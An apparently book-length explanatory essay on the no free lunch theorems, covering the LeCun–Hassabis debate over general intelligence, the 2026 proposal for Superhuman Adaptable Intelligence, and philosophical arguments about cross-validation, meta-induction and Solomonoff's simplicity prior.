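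LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. Unlike Chollet in 2017, he doesn't claim that some level of machine ability is out of reach. He objects to the word "general". The dispute goes beyond vocabulary, though, because LeCun supports his usage with a calculation and has since drawn a research programme from it.

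### Counting the functions a brain can compute

LeCun presented the calculation in his answer to Hassabis. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose each is either on or off at any moment. A yes-or-no visual task, such as saying whether there is a cat in view, is then a function that gives one answer for each pattern of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, and a function can answer yes or no to each of them, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (With two fibres there would be 4 patterns and 16 functions.)

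He compared this with the number of functions a brain could represent, which is at most 2^(3.2×10¹⁵). That limit assumes 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, each described by 32 bits, for a total of 3.2×10¹⁵ bits. A brain can't represent more functions than it has possible configurations. The exponent 3.2×10¹⁵ has 16 digits, while 2^1,000,000, the exponent in the total number of possible functions, has 301,030. A brain could therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

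LeCun had used the argument years earlier, in an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, where he concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized". The transcript gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns. The error matters because 2^(3.2×10¹⁵) is far larger than 2^1,000,000, so the mistaken count would give no reason to think that a brain lacks room for every function.

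With the right figure the arithmetic holds, but the same conclusion applies to every machine. Anything that takes B bits to describe can represent at most 2^B functions, so it can cover all the yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs only if B is at least 2^n. A chess computer with 64 kilobytes of memory could cover them for up to 19 inputs. By LeCun's figure, the brain could do so for up to 51. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could do so for up to 265, fewer than the 289 pixels in a 17-by-17 black-and-white image.

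This count gives practically zero for a chess gadget, a person and a computer the size of the universe, so it can't be used to distinguish generalists from specialists. It also gives no reason to build narrow systems instead of broad ones. A machine that outperformed people at every job in the economy would also be "ridiculously specialized" by this standard.

The count also treats every function as equally important, which brings back the uniform prior. Nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of answers, with no description much shorter than 2^1,000,000 bits. A description that long wouldn't fit in the universe, so nobody could ask a machine to perform one of these functions. A million pages of text, at 3,000 characters a page, hold about 2.4×10¹⁰ bits, so they could specify at most about 2^(2.4×10¹⁰) different tasks, far fewer than the brain's possible configurations. This doesn't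 prove that a brain can do all of those tasks, but the count gives no reason to think it can't.

LeCun knows that most of the functions are noise. He tells Manyika that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things count as simple. In the earlier interview he used the example of a gas. We know its pressure and temperature, and we call everything we don't know about its molecules heat. He thought it very possible that the molecules move in a strongly structured way that people aren't wired to perceive.

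If such hidden structure exists, it would be a real limit on human intelligence. But the case for it needs an example of a pattern that some learner could pick up and people could not, even with instruments and computers. The size of 2^(2^1,000,000) is not such an example. Chess supports LeCun's argument better, because it is a structured game that people care about but play badly compared with machines.

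### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun makes a better argument in the same interview. If someone cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, he is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, but after the scrambling, signals from adjacent points in the world would reach distant parts of the cortex.

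This argument compares two worlds that contain the same information, since scrambling the signals removes none of it. A learner with no built-in notion of neighbourhood would do equally well in both. The cortex does better with the unscrambled signals because it expects nearby points to belong together, an inductive bias that suits the way light falls on an eye. In a world where that assumption failed, the brain would lose much of its ability to learn to see. We would expect this from Wolpert's formula, in which performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems it is given.

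A person with a scrambled optic nerve might still find a way around the problem. Neighbouring fibres tend to carry similar signals, so a scientist with enough recordings could work out the original layout statistically and write a program to restore it. People with computers can therefore do what the visual cortex can't do on its own. Byrnes made the same point against Richards with his example of von Neumann, and Hassabis made a similar one with his remark about the invention of chess. LeCun judges people by how well they play chess, while Hassabis judges them by what they can produce, including the programs that beat them at it.

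### Whether a machine can learn anything computable

Hassabis's own claim faces a different objection, which is that the ability to run any program is not the ability to learn any rule. A Turing machine can run bad learning algorithms as well as good ones, and unlimited memory doesn't reveal the label of an unseen input. In the earlier example with eight inputs and five known labels, eight completions would still fit the data equally well, however fast the computer. Under a uniform prior, more data would help only by leaving fewer inputs unseen. Covering the possible inputs from LeCun's optic nerve would take on the order of 2^1,000,000 examples.

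No single program could learn every computable pattern, even with unlimited time and data. For any program that reads a sequence of bits and always guesses the next one, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program gets every bit of it wrong. The worst-case theorem in the textbooks also relies on constructing a problem that defeats a given learner. Hassabis's sentence can therefore be true only in the weaker sense that, for each computable pattern, the machine could run some program that would learn it.

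Hassabis can call brains general without the stronger version. He concedes that practical systems are limited to a range of problems, but that range could be very wide. Chollet had reached a similar position by 2019.

### The proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Two months after the exchange, LeCun and three other researchers turned the argument into a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). One of them, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, co-hosts The Information Bottleneck. The four want the field to replace AGI as its goal with a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

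They also reply to Hassabis, and to Elon Musk, who had sided with him. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, they argue, with finite memory, time and attention "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is a fair reply if "anything computable" is meant literally. But it makes the same argument as the optic-nerve count, without the numbers, and the systems the paper recommends would also handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems.

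The paper uses the no free lunch theorem to criticise some existing definitions of AGI. It argues that a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that the theorem makes definitions claiming true generality infeasible. It paraphrases the theorem as the claim that no single algorithm "works best for every problem", citing Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper, which is about search. The paraphrase is weaker than what Wolpert and Macready proved and close to what Richards said in 2022.

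In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun cites the same 1997 paper for a bolder claim, that no learning system can efficiently learn more than a few of the possible tasks. Neither of Wolpert's theorems establishes this. The counting behind the learning theorem does imply something close to it, that any learner does well on only a small share of all target functions. But a small share of a vast total can still be a vast number, as with the 10⁴⁹ sequences of coin flips in the reply to Chollet. The theorems also ignore running time, so they have no bearing on efficiency.

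Even the paper itself relies little on the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues reject only two of the seven definitions of AGI in their table as infeasible. They reject one because nobody could assess it, and four as inconsistent because they apply the word "general" to something narrower. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, is among those four, and the paper doesn't argue that such a system is impossible. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, an endorsement that first ran in Forbes, has a title that goes further than the paper does.

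The proposed replacement is broader than Hassabis's definition, since it covers everything humans can do, including physical work, and useful tasks beyond that. Its restriction to useful tasks keeps it compatible with the theorem, but a definition of AGI limited to human tasks is equally compatible. Requiring adaptation instead of ready-made ability doesn't change whether the theorem applies, because adapting to a new task is learning, which Wolpert's 1996 result covers.

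The blog post *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026) accepts the paper's claims that human intelligence is specific and that AGI has no good, objective definition, but rejects its advice that AI should specialise.

### Proteins and laundry

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". The paper argues that a system that did both would be worse at folding proteins than a specialist system, and cites the no free lunch theorem as one reason to expect this.

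We can check this by applying the theorem to both tasks at once. If we treat the name of the task as part of the input, a single target function covers both proteins and laundry. If we also assume that every such function is equally probable, known protein structures provide no information about laundry or about other proteins. The specialist and the generalist therefore both perform at chance on proteins they haven't seen.

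AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does far better than chance because proteins obey physics and have a shared evolutionary history, so known structures carry information about unknown ones. This specialist's success therefore depends on the prior not being uniform. Once the prior isn't uniform, the theorem doesn't imply that specialists and generalists perform equally well, or that either is better. Which does better depends on what the tasks have in common and on how the systems work.

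A small example shows that either a specialist or a generalist can do better. The textbook learner discussed earlier, which looks for a cut-off on a line, needs 74 examples to get its error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Suppose there are two such tasks, each with 37 examples drawn in the same way. A specialist trained on one task can guarantee only an error of about 10 percent. If the two cut-offs happen to be the same, a generalist that pools the data has 74 examples and gets the error below 5 percent on both tasks.

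If the two tasks' cut-offs are at 0.3 and 0.7, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner that uses a single cut-off for both tasks has an average error of at least 20 percent, however many examples it trains on. This is a simple case of negative transfer, where learning one task harms another. But a learner that keeps a separate cut-off for each task would do exactly as well as the two specialists, and would store one more number than either.

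Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. They also make an exception for a combined system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a dedicated part of the model, as some large language models do. This exception could cover almost any system. An agent that runs AlphaFold for questions about proteins and controls a robot arm to fold shirts predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. With the exception, their claim is only about how engineers should organise a system internally, which its users may never notice.

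### Energy, conflicting tasks and hard planning

The paper's other arguments for specialisation could be right even if the theorem is irrelevant. The paper presents one of them as a rewording of the theorem: with finite energy, a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, since the share for each task approaches zero. But Wolpert and Macready's theorem doesn't involve energy, or any resource limit other than the number of evaluations.

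The argument also assumes that every task needs its own share of a fixed budget of effort. But a child who learns one method for adding whole numbers can solve infinitely many problems, so the effort per problem is effectively zero. Splitting a budget does hurt when the tasks have little in common, though how much depends on how quickly extra effort stops improving results. The budgets also aren't equal in practice. A model useful to a billion people can attract far more investment than one for a niche, so a small part of its training budget may exceed a specialist's entire budget.

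Negative transfer is better evidence, because engineers do run into it. Tasks can compete for a model's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions during training. Larger models reduce the first problem and routing reduces the second, so neither sets a fixed limit, but both are reasons to test which tasks to train together.

Goldfeder and colleagues add an analogy with evolution. A generalist organism carries traits suited to several environments but never has the ideal combination for any one of them. They argue that markets likewise eliminate products that fall short in the areas that matter. But an animal has to carry all its traits in one body, while software can load a component when needed and unload it afterwards. Markets also reward convenience, which often favours a single product that does many things fairly well.

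Their argument from planning relies on results in computational complexity. Even simple formal versions of planning are intractable in the worst case, because the computing time grows too fast to be practical as problems get larger. An agent that handles only a restricted set of environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases. LeCun gives Manyika the example of the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. It was meant to solve any problem that could be stated as a search, but they hadn't realised that such searches, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, are usually intractable.

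These results are a strong objection to the claim that a machine can find the best plan in every situation. But they concern types of problem, so they apply to specialists too. A program that only plans routes still faces the hard cases of route planning, and a generalist can take the same shortcuts as a specialist wherever it recognises a familiar kind of problem. The paper itself says that planning is not impossible in practice, but that there is no reason to expect it to be efficient across a broad range of problems.

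LeCun has also long argued that errors compound in today's leading systems, which produce text one piece at a time. If each step is correct with probability 1 − e, then n steps are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of 500 correct steps in a row is 0.7 percent. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. The second assumption fails when a model runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again, and models now complete long programming tasks this way. Even if the argument held, it would apply equally to a narrow system that worked one step at a time.

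The paper's advice fits awkwardly with its title. It recommends self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, because specialising in many tasks "requires the ability to learn generic knowledge". LeCun tells Manyika that scientists with little data could start from a generic model trained on many sources and adjust it to their experiment. Both recommendations rely on what tasks have in common. This is a kind of specialisation, but it starts from a general model and is close to how companies already build models that do many things.

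### Evidence from generalist and specialist systems

Existing systems offer evidence for both sides, and protein models support the case for specialisation. Hassabis defends generality, but the company he runs built AlphaFold. Goldfeder and colleagues note that AlphaFold set a new standard of accuracy with training and design choices made specifically for predicting protein structures. LeCun tells Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentions a hope that more generic ones will follow.

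LeCun gives a similar example from cosmology, which he credits to Shirley Ho of the Flatiron Institute. Simulating the whole universe from the known equations is impossible. But a neural network can learn to predict what happens inside a small cube of space without working out every detail, and researchers can then scale its predictions up to a much larger volume.

Mathematics may be evidence against the paper's claim that AI must specialise. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Only three years earlier, the company was describing its models as good at grade-school maths. The result counts against the paper if the models were general-purpose systems, but would support it if OpenAI trained them for mathematics alone.

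Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised AI systems to still have an advantage as computing power grows. They accept what the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods which scale with computing power tend to outperform methods built on knowledge of a field. They therefore expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think a system that predicts protein structure will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

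That may be truer of some tasks than others. Predicting protein structures and simulating a cube of space both require turning data in a fixed format into a fixed kind of prediction, and a designer can build the whole system around that format. Research in mathematics can require reading papers, trying ideas from several branches of the subject, and writing programs to test them. Those skills are useful in many other fields, so a model can learn them from training on other material. If this explanation is right, specialist systems should hold a lead for longer in tasks with fixed formats than in tasks like mathematical research.

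None of these results comes from a controlled comparison, which would give a broad system and a narrow one the same task data and the same amount of computation, then test both on new cases. The comparison would also need a rule about tools, because a general-purpose model that is allowed to run AlphaFold can do at least as well as AlphaFold on proteins. LeCun could fairly say that the specialist made the predictions, but Hassabis could reply that people also use machines they have built to predict protein structures.

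## The claim that no learning algorithm is better justified than another

Chollet, LeCun and their critics disagreed about how widely good learning methods apply, but they all assumed that some methods are better than others. More sceptical readers of the theorems question that assumption. If all learning algorithms are equal on average, perhaps nothing justifies using the standard methods of science and machine learning rather than methods that do the exact opposite.

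### Cross-validation and its reverse

Wolpert illustrates the problem with two scientists who choose from the same list of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation. She trains each algorithm on part of her data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The other runs the same tests but keeps the algorithm with the most errors, which Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. Each scientist follows a fixed procedure that turns training data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both. If we weight each target function by the margin of victory, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation.

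Hardly anyone would choose the algorithm that does worst in cross-validation. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, since scientists also judge theories by data that played no part in creating them. Researchers argue about most other assumptions, such as a preference for smooth or simple functions, but he points out that "nobody debates" the assumption behind cross-validation. Contests that rank learning algorithms on hidden test data depend on this assumption, yet nobody has expressed it as a prior over target functions.

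Wolpert says it is difficult to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, but in a very small space they are common. One such space consists of the 256 ways of labelling eight inputs with 0 or 1. The scientists see the labels of five inputs chosen at random and choose between two algorithms that Wolpert uses in a similar example. "Majority" gives every unseen input the more common label in the training data, and "anti-majority" gives it the less common one. To cross-validate, the scientists hide each of the five labels in turn, predict it from the other four, and count a tie as half an error. The table shows how often each method is right about the three unseen inputs.

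| How the eight labels split | Number of functions | Cross-validation | Anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 to 1 | 16 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 to 2 | 56 | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 3 | 112 | 44.6% | 55.4% |
| 4 to 4 | 70 | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| All functions | 256 | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the function has six 0s and two 1s, and the training data happen to include both 1s. In cross-validation, majority makes 3.5 errors and anti-majority makes 1.5, so the procedure picks anti-majority. Anti-majority then predicts 1 for the three remaining inputs, whose labels are all 0.

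Wolpert did not need to find such cases to prove that they exist. When all the labels agree, anti-cross-validation is always wrong, so by the theorem it must beat chance on some other functions. The two methods always make opposite predictions in this example, so cross-validation must do worse than chance on those functions.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have usually outperformed Professor Jones's. One rule predicts that Smith's will continue to do better, and another predicts that Jones's will now do better. Without an assumption about which worlds are probable, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first rule, even if Jones has been searching at random.

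### Performance as a fit between learner and world

Wolpert's inner-product formula explains what cross-validation would need in order to be the better method. The version for search multiplied the probability of each function by the algorithm's performance on it. For learning, the probability of an error of size c, given data d, is

P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × M(f, h),

where the sum covers all pairs of a true function f and a theory h. P(h | d) describes the learner, and is the probability that it arrives at theory h from the data. P(f | d) describes the world, and is the probability that f is the true function, given the same data. M depends on whether theory h has an error of c when f is true.

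Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, and the data make the first 80 percent probable. A scientist who adopts the first theory 90 percent of the time is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. One who adopts it 10 percent of the time is right with probability 0.26. If the two theories are equally probable, both scientists are right half the time.

Wolpert concludes that people who use cross-validation are relying on some unstated belief about the world, and the formula supports this. But the sceptical conclusion also depends on the claim that no such belief is better than its opposite, which the formula doesn't imply.

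### Whether the sceptic may start from the uniform prior

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the sceptical conclusion. Seen labels carry no information about unseen ones under the uniform prior, so anyone who starts from that prior has already assumed that learning is impossible. It follows from this assumption that all learning methods are equally useless.

They also notice that Wolpert's claim grew stronger over time. In 1992 he wrote that nobody can rule out such a patternless world in advance, but by 1996 he was claiming that there are no distinctions between algorithms in advance. The earlier claim is true, but the later one doesn't follow from it, just as "it will rain" doesn't follow from "it may rain".

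Wolpert says that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true prior suits it. Many critics accepted this burden of proof and replied that the real world is orderly, which Wolpert had never denied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked him to justify the uniform prior. They also ask what a probability over target functions means. If it is a degree of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that rationality requires a uniform prior. If it is a physical chance, something in the universe must generate learning problems at random, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good account of what that would be.

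Without the uniform prior, only weaker results remain, such as the textbook theorem that every learner fails on some solvable problem. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves others without assigning weights to the possible sequences, for learners that watch an endless sequence of bits and try to predict the next one. If success means making no more errors after some point, any method succeeds on a countable set of sequences (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many.

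These results contradict the idea that all methods are equal. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed that for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything the first can "and more besides". So in that setting some machines are strictly better than others, though none is best.

### Algorithms that need a model as well as data

The theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main argument is that many standard algorithms also need a model, which is a set of candidate rules, or a prior over them, that the user chooses for the task. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, selects the candidate rule with the fewest errors on the training data, so it can't produce anything until someone supplies the candidates. We can therefore ask how well the method does with a given set of candidates, but not whether the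 method itself suits the world.

Learning theory answers that question. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, and there are N candidate rules and n examples. Then the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln N ÷ 2n),

whatever the source is. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 1.9 percentage points. With a million candidates, it is at most 2.6. The same calculation shows that a method that selects the rule with the most training errors will end up equally close to the worst candidate.

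Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In a simple version, the user trains m algorithms on half of the n examples and tests them on the other half. The expected error of the algorithm that tests best is within √(ln m ÷ n) of the best algorithm's, or 2.1 percentage points for 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it absurd to call two methods equally justified when one picks nearly the best algorithm and the other nearly the worst.

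The guarantees hold under every prior, including the uniform one. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because under the uniform prior the best and worst candidates both have error rates close to 50 percent, so a learner can find the best one and still do barely better than guessing. The guarantees also count errors over all inputs, while the theorem counts only unseen ones, but this difference is too small to reconcile the two results. With 40 yes-or-no features, inputs spread evenly and up to a million examples, the two error rates differ on average by less than about one in a million.

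Suppose the eight-input example instead had a trillion inputs and 10,000 training examples, with the same two algorithms. If 70 percent of the labels are 1, cross-validation predicts correctly about 70 percent of the time and anti-cross-validation about 30 percent. Anti-cross-validation can do better only when the labels split almost evenly, and then its average advantage is less than a percentage point. But almost all functions on a trillion inputs have such a split, so the uniform average is still 50 percent for both. The margins in the table were wide because the scientists had only five examples.

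Wolpert replies that these guarantees fix the function and average over the data it might have produced, whereas a scientist knows the data and wants to know the function. His 1996 paper shows that converting them into guarantees about the function given the data requires a prior. He denies that a large training set, a limited class of rules and a low error on the training data together make a low off-training-set error probable.

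Suppose a rule chosen in advance matches 100 random labels in a row. Under the uniform prior, the probability of this is about 1 in 10³⁰, too small to affect the guarantee. After such a match, someone with the uniform prior still gives the rule even odds of matching the next label. Someone who initially gave the rule a one-in-a-billion chance, and the rest to the uniform prior, is now almost certain of it. Wolpert is right that the guarantee doesn't determine which prior to hold, but it does show that someone with the uniform prior must treat the match as an enormous coincidence.

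Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model also needs a justification. They borrow a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought Hume had confused the claim that every inference from experience needs some assumption with the claim that all inferences need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor who reads scans and an engineer who predicts wear in a bridge rely on different assumptions, and each can defend theirs with evidence about scans or steel. That evidence rests on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so there is always another assumption to justify. But this is the old problem of induction, and they conclude that the theorems do not deepen it.

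### Whether "as many priors" avoids the problem

Wolpert denies that his argument depends on the uniform prior, since two algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible priors. Loosely speaking, he says, "as many priors" favour one algorithm as the other. He calls this the main message of the theorems.

An average over priors also needs weights, though, and Wolpert's proof makes them uniform. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that this repeats the assumption of uniformity one level up, because a uniform average over priors gives back a uniform prior over outcomes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald raise the same objection. Wolpert's own derivation confirms it, because it relies on each function having the same probability after averaging over all the priors.

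Two coin flips show how much depends on the choice of priors. The four possible sequences are heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. If we average over every way of dividing probability among them, each gets 1/4, so a head on the first flip doesn't change the probability of a head on the second. If we instead average only over the priors that describe a single coin with an unknown bias, giving each bias equal weight, heads-heads gets 1/3 and heads-tails gets 1/6. After one head, the probability of another is then 2/3, as in Laplace's rule.

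Both calculations average uniformly over priors, but learning is impossible under only one of them. The phrase "as many priors" therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen which priors to include and how to weight them.

Part of Wolpert's claim holds without any weights. If two algorithms have equal totals over all functions but perform differently on some of them, then some priors favour one and some favour the other. But the existence of a prior that favours anti-cross-validation doesn't make anti-cross-validation as reasonable as cross-validation. That would also require a reason to take the priors that favour each method equally seriously.

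### Dotan's argument about scientific theories

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Ravit Dotan (2020) applies the theorem to a long debate about whether non-epistemic values (moral, political or practical ones) have a role in deciding which scientific theories to accept. She argues that because of the theorem, predictive accuracy can't favour one theory over another. She thinks the theorem also undermines attempts to defend other traditional virtues of theories purely as guides to the truth. She sees non-epistemic values as the natural way to choose between theories when these grounds fail.

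She gives all possible outcomes equal weight to avoid assuming anything about the world. This applies the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when we know no reason to favour any of them. The principle has a well-known flaw, Bertrand's paradox, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated with a factory that makes cubes.

Suppose the cubes have sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that the next cube's side is at most 1 centimetre. If we divide the cubes by side length into two classes, with a boundary at 1 centimetre, the probability is 1/2. If we divide them by the area of a face, which is at most 4 square centimetres, into four classes of equal width, the probability that the area is at most 1 square centimetre is 1/4. Dividing them by volume gives eight classes and a probability of 1/8. These are three different probabilities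 for the same event, because a cube with a side of at most 1 centimetre also has a face of at most 1 square centimetre and a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre.

To avoid the contradiction, we have to choose one description as the right one, and that choice is an assumption about the factory. The paradox doesn't affect Wolpert's theorem, which starts from a fixed list of inputs and labels, but it does affect Dotan's argument, which depends on equal weights following from having no assumptions.

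She could answer that we should also use our values to choose the description. But the obvious way to choose one is to find out how the factory sets its machines, which is a question of evidence. And if the uniform prior held, a scientist who chose theories for moral reasons would predict no better than one who chose at random. There are other arguments for giving values a role in science. One, which doesn't need the theorem, is that the evidence we demand before we declare a drug safe should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

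### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz tries to justify learning from experience without assuming anything about which worlds are probable. He looks for a method that, whatever the world is like, does at least as well in the long run as any other method available to it. He doesn't try to prove that induction will succeed. His candidate is meta-induction, which tracks how well each available method has predicted so far and averages their current predictions, giving more weight to the methods with better records. Computer scientists study the same idea as online learning with expert advice.

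Schurz notes that copying the most successful method so far doesn't work in every world. Suppose there are two methods, and whichever one we copy is wrong in the next round while the other is right. Each method is right about half the time, but we are wrong every time. A weighted average of their predictions avoids this problem because it never relies entirely on one method. When the two records are close, it predicts something near 1/2 and loses about half a point a round, which is close to each method's average loss.

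One common version, exponential weighting, has a guaranteed limit on how far it can fall behind the best method. If predictions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is the distance from the truth, then after n rounds with K methods, its total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most √(n ln K ÷ 2). With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 107, or 0.01 per round. Over 100 rounds, it could be as much as 0.11 per round. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events, so it needs no prior.

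Under a uniform prior over sequences, however, every method, including meta-induction, still loses half a point per round on average. Schurz explains that in the long run this prior gives a probability of zero to all the sequences in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods. But there are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones in which an intelligent method has a chance of succeeding. In the short run, meta-induction usually does slightly worse than the best method. Schurz considers this an acceptable drawback given that meta-induction does well in orderly worlds and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones.

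Wolpert accepts the mathematics and counts meta-induction as one of several known "free lunches". This one arises because algorithms with equal averages can differ in the size of their wins and losses. If method A beats method B by 30 points on one function and loses to it by 1 point on each of 30 others, their averages are equal, but A never scores more than 1 point below B. Wolpert calls such asymmetries head-to-head distinctions.

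He denies that they solve Hume's problem, because in standard Bayesian decision theory a rational person chooses by expected loss and ignores the largest regret. But calculating expected loss requires a prior, and the sceptic has given no reason to adopt a prior under which all methods are equal. Someone who trusts no prior can sensibly choose the method that limits their regret.

Wolpert criticized the prior behind Laplace's rule in an argument against Schurz, who replies that he doesn't recommend any single prior. Schurz adds that a prior in this sense is a degree of belief held before any experience, so measurements of how particles are distributed can't show it to be wrong.

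Wolpert also objects, more practically, that the guarantee is weak for real science, because scientists compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch between them after every observation. The guarantee also covers only the methods that meta-induction has access to, and if all of them are useless, meta-induction will be too. Within those limits, we can still use the guarantee to answer a sceptic who recommends anti-cross-validation. We can add its predictions to the pool, and if they turn out to be the best, meta-induction will learn to follow them.

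## The claim that a preference for simple explanations answers the theorems

Meta-induction can follow only the methods in its pool, so a natural next step is to include every computer program. Because the pool is then infinite, the programs can't all have the same weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length, proposed giving shorter programs more weight. This turns Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simple explanations, into a prior. Some researchers see this prior as an answer to the no free lunch theorems.

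### Weighting rules by their length

A toy programming language shows what such weights do. We keep the eight three-bit inputs, with five known labels that all equal the first bit. Programs in this language come in two types, and the first bit of the program selects the type:

- After a 0, three more bits pick one of eight named rules. The label can equal the first, second or third bit, or the opposite of one of these, or it can always be 0 or always be 1.
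- After a 1, eight more bits list the eight labels outright.

A named rule therefore takes 4 bits and a list takes 9. Each of the 256 functions has at least one program.

Now suppose a program of length L has the weight 2^(−L), the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. "First bit" starts with a weight of 1/16, and no other named rule fits the five labels. Eight lists also fit, with a weight of 1/512 each, or 1/64 in total. "First bit" therefore has four fifths of the weight that remains after the data, and the lists have one fifth. For any unseen input, half of the lists give each label. A learner that predicts the first bit has an expected accuracy of 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 90 percent, compared with 50 percent under the uniform prior.

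### Solomonoff's mixture of all programs

Solomonoff used a language that can express any computation. Suppose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, reads random coin flips as its program. The weight of a string of bits x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p that makes the computer print x, leaving out those that merely add bits to a shorter program that already does so. To predict the next bit, Solomonoff induction divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1 unless one rescales them.

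*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) proves the main guarantee in one line. If a rival predictor has a program of L bits, the mixture includes it with a weight of about 2^(−L), and so gives any data at least 2^(−L) times the probability the rival gives. With losses measured in bits, as in the coin example, the mixture's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most about L. For a 1,000-bit rival and a million predictions, the excess averages at most about 0.001 bits per prediction.

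### Lattimore and Hutter's free lunch

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, applied a rescaled version of this prior to Wolpert's setting. The inputs are all strings of n bits, the labels are 0 or 1, and the learner sees all but a fixed number k of the labels. They proved that if n is large enough, some algorithm has an expected error below one half on the unseen inputs. Under the uniform prior, the expected error would be exactly one half.

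Their algorithm predicts 1 whenever all the training labels are 1. The function "always 1" has a short program for every n, so its probability stays above some fixed positive value. A function that equals 1 on the training inputs and 0 on some unseen input needs a program that also specifies the exception, and its probability shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the training labels include a 0, the algorithm uses whichever constant answer does better on average over the remaining functions, which does at least as well as chance.

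The proven advantage is very small, and Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result "extremely weak". With 20-bit inputs and k = 3, the learner would see 1,048,573 labels and have to predict three, and the proof doesn't show that 20 bits are enough for the result to hold. The advantage also comes entirely from data with no 0s.

Their second theorem is more useful, and it doesn't average over functions at all. It concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training labels. Suppose the training inputs are a small random share of a large set of inputs, and the set itself is easy to describe. If the target function has a complexity of K bits, the algorithm's error rate on unseen inputs is at most roughly

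2K ÷ (number of training examples).

For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 training examples out of a million inputs, the formula gives a limit of about 2 percent. A patternless function on the same inputs has a complexity of about a million bits, so the formula gives 2,000 percent, which is no limit. Almost all functions are patternless, so the theorem is compatible with Wolpert's.

The random choice of training inputs matters too. Lattimore and Hutter label each of the sixteen four-bit strings with its first bit, then train the algorithm on the eight strings that begin with 0. "Always 0" is probably the simplest rule that fits those eight, but it mislabels all of the other eight. If the training inputs are instead chosen by coin flips, the algorithm will very likely find the right rule.

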